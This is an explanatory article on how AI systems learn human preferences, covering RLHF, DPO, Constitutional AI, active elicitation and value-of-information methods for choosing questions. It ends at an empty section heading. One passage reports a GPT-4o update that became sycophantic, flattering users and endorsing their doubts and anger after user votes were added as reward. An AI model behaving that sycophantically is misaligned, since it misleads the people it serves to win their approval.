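# Active elicitation of human preferences in AI alignment

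## How AI systems learn from preferences collected in advance

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with what people intend, prefer and find acceptable. Part of the problem is giving the system information about what people want. Elicitation means finding out what a person wants by interacting with them. In active elicitation, the AI system chooses what to ask, whom to ask and when, based on what it does not yet know. Most of today's language models instead learned about human preferences by training on a large set of human judgements that their developers had collected beforehand.

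A language model starts out predicting how a text continues, which is a different skill from helping the person who typed it. Nobody can write down every behaviour that would count as helpful, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it. Developers therefore show people examples of a model's behaviour and let them judge.

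### The standard pipeline

The best-known way to train AI systems on preferences collected in advance is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. Explanations of RLHF still usually start with this paper's method.

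The process begins with prompts, the requests that a model has to answer. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out early versions on a test page. Customers seldom sent plain GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction, so the annotators, whom OpenAI paid to judge outputs, wrote the prompts for the first version themselves. OpenAI picked about 40 annotators with a screening test. They wrote example answers for part of a set of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers in that set.

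An annotator then ranked between four and nine answers, most of them from the imitation-trained model, for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that collecting choices is practical because people can reliably say which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one.

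The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for answers that annotators would tend to prefer. People took no part in the last step. The language model answered prompts from another set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because a reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

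Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

### From comparisons to scores

A choice between two answers is not yet a number. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

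P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a tenant asks for help with an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. Answer A is short and firm, answer B is long and apologetic, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that an annotator picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 0 would give 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give about 73%.

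To fit the reward model, training works backward from the recorded choices, adjusting the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. If 60 out of 100 annotators pick the short email, the best-fitting score gap is ln(60/40), or roughly 0.4.

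That 0.4 could arise in two very different ways. Everyone might lean slightly towards the short email and choose a bit erratically, or 60 people might firmly want the short one while 40 firmly want the other. The formula gives the same number in both cases. Standard practice assumes the first, since, as Halpern and colleagues point out, it treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

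The formula predicts the average annotator's choices rather well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an early assistant at Anthropic and compared predicted probabilities with actual choices. The two matched closely for a reward model trained only on comparisons about helpfulness, while a model also trained on comparisons about harmfulness was slightly under-confident. The scores became unreliable when training pushed the language model towards answers that scored much higher than the annotated ones.

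### Skipping the reward model, and most of the annotators

Fitting one network in order to train another is laborious, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to avoid it. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal of the pipeline's last step, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. For any reward function that problem has an exact solution. Turning the solution around expresses the reward in terms of the trained model:

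r(answer) = β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π(answer) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, and π₀(answer) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. The formula then predicts the annotator's choice from the language model's own probabilities, and ordinary training can fit this prediction directly to the recorded comparisons. This requires neither a separate reward model nor new answers from the language model during training. Rafailov and colleagues state that they assume a "static dataset of comparisons", and they add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets rather than gather new judgements. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how experts evaluate answers, counts both RLHF and DPO as standard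 tools.

A second shortcut is to have a language model supply some of the labels instead of people. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote around ten principles in plain English. They gave a language model a harmful request and two candidate replies, and asked which reply was better according to one of the principles. The model's choices replaced human labels on harmfulness, while people still provided the labels on helpfulness. Ordinary RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, so this method greatly reduces the amount of human labeling. Human judges who compared the finished models also found the result less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

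AI feedback of this kind is now routine. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Other developers use rubrics, lists of written criteria for scoring an answer. In these cases people contribute only a text, but they still write it before the model learns from it.

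### What the developer settles before learning starts

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance which prompts to use, which answers to show, whom to ask and what form replies can take. These decisions affect what the model can learn.

OpenAI's customers, whose prompts were used to train InstructGPT, came for most of the project from a waiting list that had started with the company's own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. Annotators were also told to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. This rule is sensible for getting clean data, but it removes the requests for which asking the user a clarifying question would have been most useful.

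The ranking of two answers can also depend on which other answers are in the pool. Halpern and colleagues survey a result showing that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by how often each one beats a rival drawn at random from the pool. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short email to the apologetic one. If those are the only two answers, the short email scores higher. If the pool also includes a rude email, it might lose to the short email 60% of the time and to the apologetic email 90% of the time. The short email then wins 60% of its comparisons on average and the apologetic one wins 65%, so the apologetic email scores higher, even though 60% of people still prefer the short one to it.

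InstructGPT's annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. To limit costs, each comparison was usually judged by only one annotator. When several judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time. In Anthropic's early project, some 20 annotators at one stage produced about 80% of the data, and they agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. InstructGPT's annotators could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but they could not see the setting in which a customer meant to use the answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who has only the prompt may misjudge what its writer intended.

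Annotators can state their preferences in several forms. Lambert shows interfaces with a five-point scale that allows ties, an eight-point scale that forces a choice, a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a gallery from which the annotator picks one image. Nearly everyone reduces these replies to a winner and a loser before training, which discards much of the detail. Bai and colleagues, for instance, collected the strength of each preference in their helpful-and-harmless project, then dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Psychologists have also long asked whether people have stable preferences for such a scale to record.

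In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build alignment data, Song (2026) says that the literature is organised around training objectives and that the construction of the data is "often treated implicitly". Song divides that construction into generating candidate answers, judging them, and converting the judgements into a training signal. This scheme is useful, but it treats prompts as random draws from a given distribution and has no stage for deciding what is worth asking. It also treats the choice of judge mainly as a choice between humans and AI models. Song does list criteria that differ from prompt to prompt, and goals that change while a system is in use, as open problems.

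Commercial secrecy also obscures how preference data is collected and processed, which Lambert calls the most opaque part of the modern process. A typical contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and covers several batches, and the buyer discards much of the data in the first few. Outsiders usually don't see the instructions given to annotators.

### In what sense the feedback is "fixed"

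Some developers continue collecting judgements after the first set. During the last phase of their project, Bai and colleagues gave annotators retrained assistants to judge about once a week for five weeks. This added 22,000 comparisons about helpfulness to the existing 96,000, and annotators clearly preferred the resulting models. Meta's Llama 2 project also worked in weekly rounds, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It began with about 1.5 million existing public comparisons and kept them in the training mix throughout. Developers still use paid judges, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

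AI products also supply preference data. Anthropic (2026) says that the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback and bug reports from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests in which a small share of users try a candidate model while the company tracks their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. It also reports that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal, and that the model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts and anger. The small-scale test had looked good because users liked the model. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the votes, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The company withdrew the update within days.

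Fixed feedback consists of human judgements that a developer collects before a model learns from them, with the questions chosen in advance. Feedback can be fixed in this sense even if it is collected in weekly rounds. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a round in which the developer draws prompts at random, samples two answers to each from the current models, and collects a great many preferences before updating anything. The questions change from round to round because the models that write the answers change. Song calls alignment data "dynamic and policy-dependent" for this reason, a policy being the model that produces the answers. But in a plain round nobody selects questions by how informative their answers would be, so a pair that the reward model already orders with 99% confidence goes to an annotator just as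 a pair it orders with barely 50% confidence does. Some methods select comparisons by the model's uncertainty, which relaxes the requirement that questions be chosen in advance.

A thumbs-down comes from an actual user, which is an advantage over a stranger's guess about what the user wants. But the user volunteers it, the system hasn't asked a specific question, and any improvement from training on it benefits the people who talk to a later model.

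Other people's choices have already shaped what the model offers the tenant with the broken boiler as a good email. The model may still ask whether the landlord is a friend. How readily it asks probably depends partly on whether earlier annotators preferred replies that asked such questions to replies that did the task without asking.

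## The case for treating elicitation as a separate problem

An assistant that asks the tenant whether the landlord is a friend is doing active elicitation. It starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the user might want. It updates this belief after each answer and uses it to choose the next question. It also has to decide when to stop asking and write the email. A sign-up form with the same ten questions for everybody is also elicitation, but it isn't active because a person's answers don't affect later questions.

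### Three neighbouring problems

Active elicitation is most closely related to active learning. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), the key idea of active learning is that an algorithm can reach higher accuracy from fewer labelled examples if it may choose which examples to learn from. The algorithm sends an unlabelled example to an "oracle", typically a human annotator, who returns the label. Every question therefore asks for a label, any competent annotator can answer it, and success is measured by accuracy per label. In active elicitation, the system can write a question that nobody prepared, the person answering is usually the person whose wishes are at stake, and success means that this person gets what they want. The two overlap when a system picks examples for its own user to label.

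A system can also infer what someone wants from what they do. A travel assistant that sees a user book the aisle seat six times can conclude, without asking, that the user likes aisle seats. Researchers call this technique inverse reinforcement learning, since it works backwards from actions to the reward behind them. Its weakness is that the system only gets evidence from what people happen to do, and the same behaviour can have several explanations. The slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the example of a peer reviewer who writes long reports. The reviewer may be thorough, or may just have a light teaching load. Seeing more long reports won't show which explanation is right, but asking the reviewer might.

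Aggregation, or combining many people's preferences into one decision, is another separate task. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, divide alignment with human values into eliciting the values, reconciling them and training the model. They elicited values by having a chatbot interview 500 Americans about three divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and reconciled them by asking the participants which of two values was wiser in that context. Better interviews would not have removed the need for reconciliation, because the participants disagreed and the aim was one guide for one model. Aggregation may be unnecessary when every user gets a separate reply, as the tenant does.

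People's incentives to be honest also differ between the two settings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that annotators whose answers go into a pooled model may gain by misreporting their preferences, much as voters sometimes gain by voting tactically. A user whose answer affects only their own reply has little reason to misreport. The two tasks do overlap in choosing whom to ask. In the Stanford example, a system that mostly questions productive reviewers learns little about junior ones.

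### A formal statement

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, put the problem into a formula. Let f stand for the user's own judgement. It takes an input x, such as a news article, and returns what the user would say about it, such as a rating. An elicitation policy E is any procedure for interacting with the user. It produces a specification s, which could be a set of labelled examples, a paragraph of instructions or the transcript of a conversation. A learning algorithm then turns s into a model f̂(s) that tries to reproduce f. The best elicitation policy minimises

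the average over users of [ α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s)) ]

C(s) is the effort the user put into the specification, such as the number of words typed. A is the mismatch between the user's judgements and the model's, such as the average gap between their ratings over a set of test articles. The weights α and β set how much extra effort a given gain in accuracy is worth.

Most work on preference learning takes s as given and tries to improve the step from s to f̂(s). Li and colleagues instead optimise the process that produces s. They average over users, but the bracketed term compares each user with a model built from that user's own specification, so the average doesn't blend different users' preferences.

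The formula also takes f as given. A question that changed the user's mind would change f, and neither term accounts for that. The system that Li and colleagues built does not explicitly optimise the formula. In their experiment, they had a language model interview people, fixed the time at five minutes per person, and compared the mismatch.

The same paper sorts existing methods by whether the next question can depend on earlier answers, and by whether the person has to label examples or may write freely.

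| | Passive: the person specifies everything in one go | Interactive: later questions can depend on earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Supervised learning, including the rankings and comparisons behind RLHF and DPO | Active learning from a pool of examples |
| Free text | Prompting: the user writes instructions | Generative active task elicitation: a language model writes questions and the user answers in words |

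Li and colleagues use the example of a tennis fan to show why the cells differ. Someone who says they enjoy tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve. A prompt settles this only if the user thinks to mention it. Active learning can settle it if the pool contains articles of both kinds, while a system that writes its own questions can ask directly. The table leaves out who is answering. InstructGPT's annotators and a reader rating articles for their own news feed fall into the same cell, even though only the reader knows what the reader wants.

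Li and colleagues argue that recent efforts to align language models trained them on fixed datasets and "overlooked the complexity of eliciting those preferences in the first place". This is a fair description of the standard pipeline, but not of research as a whole. Their own bibliography includes work on adaptive questioning from 2000 and on eliciting requirements from software customers from the early 1990s. Elicitation has also received more attention since. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026), for example, presents a system built around elicitation, in which one component sets up a model of the preferences that matter in a domain and another selects the questions. Tiwari tested it on investment portfolios with simulated users, which are computer-generated stand-ins with assigned preferences.

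### The argument in four premises

A complaint about neglect doesn't show that elicitation needs separate treatment. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Fixed feedback settles the questions before the learner knows what it is unsure of.
2. What this user wants on this task often cannot be recovered from data about other people.
3. Users rarely volunteer it.
4. Training on fixed feedback does not by itself teach a model to find it out.

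If all four hold, better training data alone will not produce a system that knows what its current user wants. The system has to find this out while it works, and it can do so well or badly regardless of how good its answers are otherwise.

### Questions chosen too early

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, point out that developers often define rewards and collect demonstrations before training begins, when people know least about what information would help the learner. By contrast, a person working with a colleague explains a little, watches what the colleague does, and then explains the part that went wrong.

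Collecting more data doesn't fully repair an early choice of questions, because the fitted ranking can depend on which other answers are in the pool, as it did with the tenant's three emails. In a constructed example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), two answers are each the favourite of half the users, and a third is middling for everyone. When the third answer's share of the alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, DPO's top answer switches from one favourite to the other. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car, where a modest change in the mix of alternatives changed which response ranked first.

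Developers can relax this premise by collecting judgements in rounds, or by sending annotators the comparisons on which the reward model is least certain. Both methods help reduce uncertainty about annotators in general, but they can't resolve uncertainty about a particular user, because that arises only when the user begins using the system, after data collection has ended.

### Other people's answers

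Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant the same question about back pain. 60% want a technical answer that names the discs and nerves involved, 40% want a simple one, and nobody is satisfied with the wrong kind. The developer estimates these shares from labels recording which kind earlier users chose. With 100 labels, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 the error falls to about half a point. But the extra labels don't show which answer a particular new user wants. Without that information, the best policy is still to send everyone the technical answer, which fails 400 people. Randomly sending 60% of users the technical answer and 40% the simple one would fail 480 on average. If the assistant instead asks each user which kind they want and gets truthful replies, it can give all 1,000 the right answer.

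The objective of Li and colleagues can be used to decide whether the question is worth asking. Suppose a wrong answer bothers a user as much as having to answer ten questions. If the assistant sends everyone the technical answer and 40% of users don't want it, the average burden is 0.4 × 10, or four questions per user. Asking is better, because it burdens each user with only one. If only 5% didn't want the technical answer, the average burden of not asking would be half a question, and the assistant should just answer.

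*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) describes the same failure in training, where a single reward model follows the majority group and ignores the minority. The minority may also have more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms students who need the money. The family's income, which one question would reveal, is an example of what they call hidden context, information that affects people's judgements but never reaches the reward model.

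Instead of asking, a model can give a compromise answer. This sometimes works. A plain summary followed by technical detail might satisfy both kinds of back-pain patient, though they would have to read a little more. But fixed feedback can also favour compromises that please hardly anyone. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. DPO ranks medium summaries first, even though long and short ones each give higher average satisfaction.

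Whether asking would help depends on why the labels split 60 to 40. As with the tenant's email, people may firmly disagree or may all share the same slight lean. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add that a forced choice may hide indifference. If 20% want the technical answer and 80% have no preference, half of those 80% will pick it when forced to choose, which again makes 60%. They prove that no number of anonymous either/or choices is enough to distinguish these cases. Asking removes the error if users firmly disagree. If they share a slight lean, their answers would mostly be noise, and if most are indifferent, the technical answer already suits everyone.

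Saravanan and colleagues show that two changes to data collection would reveal whether a 60/40 split comes from firm disagreement between people or a slight lean they all share. The first is to give the same annotator the same comparison twice. Two different annotators disagree 48% of the time in either case (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). But annotators contradict their own earlier choices 48% of the time if they share a slight lean, and never if they firmly disagree with each other. The second change is to allow "no preference" as an answer, which exposes indifference. Both changes improve fixed feedback and would help a developer learn where a question is worth asking, but the developer still wouldn't know which side the next user is on.

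The premise is weakest when users leave clues. Someone who writes "L5 radiculopathy" has in effect already answered the question, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may not need to ask it. The 40% error applies to users the system cannot tell apart.

### What users leave unsaid

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) assume in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* that people seldom say what they want at the start. If they did, elicitation would not matter much. In one of the paper's test conversations, a simulated user asks for restaurant tips for a trip to Mumbai but mentions avoiding spicy food only when the assistant asks about diet.

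Evidence from real conversations is mixed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and 79% of the failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In one very common pattern, which they call the silent mismatch, the model gives a plausible answer that serves a different goal from the user's. But 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so many of these users had little opportunity to object. In longer conversations, the invisible share drops to 50%. Current models fail much less often on the same requests. Most of their failures still count as invisible, but that comparison also used single exchanges, so it can't show whether users would have complained.

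Users who stay in a conversation often give feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) analyses the larger collection from which Potts and Sudhof drew their sample, and reports that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn are new attempts with feedback. Few people get that far, though, because the average conversation lasts only about two and a half turns. Li and colleagues cite a finding that as many as 30% of natural chats contain explicit feedback, most commonly a rephrased request. It is therefore too strong to say that users "rarely" correct a bad answer. The word fits better for preferences stated in advance. Some tasks also allow no correction. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an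 extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out.

Even people who try to state their preferences have trouble doing it. Ellis and Huang asked 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times and then to write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 71% of each person's later choices from the instructions and 74% from the earlier choices. The gap is small, but instructions written by an AI in the same situation did about as well as the choice data, so the useful information could be put into words and the participants struggled to do it. Participants also correctly picked whether their instructions or their choices would work better for them only about as often as chance.

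In other cases the person has no preference to report yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation on at least one feature before answering. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how AI agents work with users, includes preferences that users form only once the agent mentions a relevant fact, so no direct question can draw them out beforehand. Elicitation in these cases has to include examples and explanations.

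When users leave out a requirement, the model has to infer it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time by default. Prompts that left requirements out were also twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed.

### Why training on answers does not teach asking

Suppose an annotator must choose between two replies to the back-pain question, a clear technical answer and the clarifying question "Would you like a technical or a simple explanation?" Asking would lead to a better answer, but the annotator sees neither the user's response nor that answer. Annotators will tend to choose the technical answer because it satisfies 60% of users immediately, while the clarifying question has not yet satisfied anyone. A reward model trained on many such choices will give low scores to questions,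 including useful ones. Developers could instead have annotators judge whole conversations by how they end, which the standard comparison of two replies to one prompt doesn't show.

Tests of personalisation can miss poor elicitation. Tsaknakis and colleagues observe that most of them check whether a model follows user preferences it already knows, which is a different skill from uncovering those it doesn't know. *UserBench* (2025) tested the second skill and found that the models of mid-2025 uncovered few preferences by asking. Some newer models do ask a lot. Saracay and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions when simulated users could answer anything.

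The words "by itself" matter in this premise. Woodward and colleagues trained an agent together with a second agent that knew the task, and the first agent learned, without demonstrations, to seek information. A system can evidently learn to ask if its training includes someone to ask and a shared result that depends on the answer.

### Four rival views

Critics can accept much of this and still deny that elicitation is a problem of its own.

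Some treat elicitation as a matter of data efficiency. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the cost of human labels as the reason for choosing comparisons carefully. On the data-efficiency view, a developer who could afford enough labels would have nothing left to solve.

Others would treat elicitation as part of the general problem of acting under uncertainty. In their view, a question is one action among many, and an agent that competently pursued the user's goals would ask whenever asking helped, without needing a separate theory of questions.

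A third group believes a model can predict what a user wants without interrupting them, if it knows enough about people in general and has a little of that user's history. Ellis and Huang found that just two of a person's past choices predicted what they wanted as well as their written instructions did.

The last view is that there may be no settled preference to elicit. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators' responses don't reflect any underlying preference. Saracay and colleagues hold that people construct many preferences during the conversation. If so, asking a question may help create the answer.

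## How to choose the most useful question

Before writing to the landlord, the assistant could ask the tenant dozens of questions, such as whether the landlord is a friend, how firm the email should be, and whether to mention the lease. Most people will put up with only a few, so the assistant needs a way to compare the options. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, produced the main methods decades before language models existed, and current systems still use them.

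### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard illustrated his 1966 theory of information value with a company bidding for a contract. The work could cost the company anything from 0 to 1, in some unit of money, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the company's best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is about 0.28. Knowing the lowest rival bid in advance would add another 0.28, because the company could bid just below it or stay out, while knowing the cost would add only 0.01. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. Howard concluded that one cannot tell from probabilities alone how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

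Decision analysts measure the value of information in several ways. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists the expected gain in money, the expected gain in utility, and the highest price worth paying for the information. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a particular person. In elicitation, the natural measure is the gain in the user's utility, but this utility is also what the system is uncertain about.

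### Updating a belief after an answer

To value a question, a system has to work out what it would believe after each possible answer. Suppose that 80% of tenants in this position want a firm email and 20% want a gentle one. The assistant considers asking whether the landlord is a friend. Of the tenants who want a gentle email, 90% would say yes. Of those who want a firm one, 10% would. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a new belief:

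P(gentle | yes) = P(yes | gentle) × P(gentle) / P(yes)

The chance of a yes is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so a yes raises the probability that this tenant wants a gentle email from 20% to 0.18/0.26, or 69%. A no lowers it to 0.02/0.74, or about 3%. The updated probability is the starting point for the next question.

The rule needs a starting belief, called a prior, and a model of how people with each preference would answer. Either can be wrong. If the prior gives some preference a probability of zero, no answer can raise it. If the answer model leaves out misunderstandings, the system becomes too confident after a single reply. This use of the rule also assumes that the user's preference stays the same during the questioning.

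### Three ways to score a question

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is, in bits:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the possibilities, and p is the probability of each. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80/20 belief has 0.72 bits, and certainty has 0.

The simplest rule for choosing questions is uncertainty sampling. The system asks the question whose answer it is least able to predict, as measured by entropy.

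Information gain is the expected fall in the system's uncertainty from hearing the answer. Write θ for what the user wants and r for a possible answer to question q. Then

IG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(r) · H(θ | r)

where H(θ | r) is the entropy of the belief after answer r. The same quantity equals the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have if the system already knew θ. That subtraction removes unpredictability that comes from noise and so says nothing about the user.

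Value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome for the user. If U(a, θ) is the utility of action a to a user who wants θ, then

VOI(q) = Σ P(r) · max E[U(a, θ) | r] − max E[U(a, θ)]

Each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is what the user can expect if the system hears the answer and then picks the best action. The second is what the user can expect if the system acts without asking.

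These rules can favor different questions. Suppose the assistant is also unsure, 50/50, whether the tenant likes worked examples in explanations. That preference doesn't affect an email about a boiler and is unrelated to the tone the tenant wants. An email in the right tone is worth 1 to the tenant and one in the wrong tone is worth 0. Without asking a question, the assistant should write a firm email, which is worth 0.8 on average. Asking directly about tone raises that to 1, so the question is worth 0.2. Asking about worked examples leaves the average at 0.8, so that question is worth nothing, even though it yields more bits of information.

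| Question | Entropy of the answer | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like worked examples? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Should the email be firm or gentle? | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.2 |
| Is the landlord a friend? | 0.83 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.1 |
| A confusing yes/no question that tenants answer at random | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the confusing question equal to the one about worked examples. Information gain correctly rules out the confusing question but still ranks the question about worked examples above the one about tone. Only value of information ranks the question about tone first. It also depends on the stakes: if the wrong tone did ten times as much harm, the value of asking about tone would rise from 0.2 to 2, while the information gain would stay at 0.72 bits.

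The question about worked examples has an information gain of 1 bit only because the assistant's belief covers that preference. If the belief covered only tone, the gain would be zero. A designer can therefore bring information gain closer to value of information by choosing carefully what the belief covers.

Value of information is harder to use than information gain, though it seems the better criterion. It requires a utility for every action the system might take, which for a language model includes every text it could write. It is also calculated for a particular decision, so it can miss an answer's later uses. For example, knowing whether the tenant wants worked examples will be useful if the assistant later explains tax rules to the same tenant. *Action*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, distinguishes a measurement perspective, which aims to reduce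 uncertainty, from a reward-maximisation perspective, which aims to manage uncertainty while making good decisions. Information gain suits the first purpose and value of information the second.

### From theory to patients

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, developed a method based on the value of information and tried it on prenatal testing. Tests that detect conditions such as Down's syndrome also raise the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a woman weighs one outcome against the other. Clinicians often applied a single utility function to all patients and so recommended testing every woman over 35.

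Chajewska and colleagues start with a prior estimated from the utilities of 51 pregnant women, recorded in an earlier project, and treat a new patient as a random draw from a similar population. Their system finds the best course of action under its current belief and estimates how much utility the patient would lose, on average, if it recommended that course now. If the expected loss is below a chosen threshold, it stops. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its belief, and repeats the process.

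Each question is a standard gamble, which decision analysts have long used to quantify preferences. The patient chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, a patient who prefers the guaranteed outcome at p = 0.7 must value it at more than 0.7.

Since p can take any value, there are infinitely many such questions. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question about an outcome is always at a utility where two courses of action are equally good. An answer cannot change the recommendation if it leaves the patient's utilities well inside the region where one course is best. The system therefore has to check only a short list of questions.

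The model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the system needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendations led to an average utility loss of 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some losses were much larger than average, including one of 0.28 under the looser threshold. The test took its answers from utilities the women had stated earlier, so it left out any new mistakes a patient might make while answering. But the chosen questions were usually far from the point where the patient would hesitate, which should make them easier to answer.

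### Looking more than one question ahead

Chajewska and colleagues score each question as if it were the last one. This rule is called myopic, and it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose tenants who want a gentle email say yes to an indirect question 70% of the time, and other tenants say yes 30% of the time. One yes raises the probability that a tenant wants a gentle email from 20% to 37%. The assistant would write a firm email after either answer, so the question has no value on its own. After independent yeses to two such questions, the probability reaches 58% and the assistant writes a gentle email instead.

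Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example in which a myopic system asks nothing, even though two questions could lead to a better choice. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05, but the system does not know which two. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75 or one of six gambles, each with an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes. One answer can narrow the six possible pairs to two, but the best gamble is then worth only about 0.73 on average. The system would still take the safe option, so every question has a one-step value of zero. A second answer could identify the pair, and the matching gamble is worth about 0.95.

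Boutilier's remedy is to plan the whole conversation as a POMDP, a model of acting over time when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the user's utility function. The system's actions are its questions and its final decisions, and the answers are its observations. The value V of a belief b is then

V(b) = max { best expected utility from acting now, max over q of [ −c(q) + Σ P(r) · V(b after r) ] }

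where c(q) is the cost of asking question q. (Boutilier also discounts later rewards slightly.) V appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes the value of everything the system could ask afterwards, and the same formula settles whether to ask at all.

The formula is hard to solve because a belief over utilities can take infinitely many forms, so Boutilier approximated the solution. For a toy problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of the computation took about 3.3 hours in advance, and the system could then pick each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was so crude that the system frequently looped or asked nonsensical questions. Most practical systems still plan only one question ahead, which works well when a single answer can change the decision.

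### Choosing without probabilities

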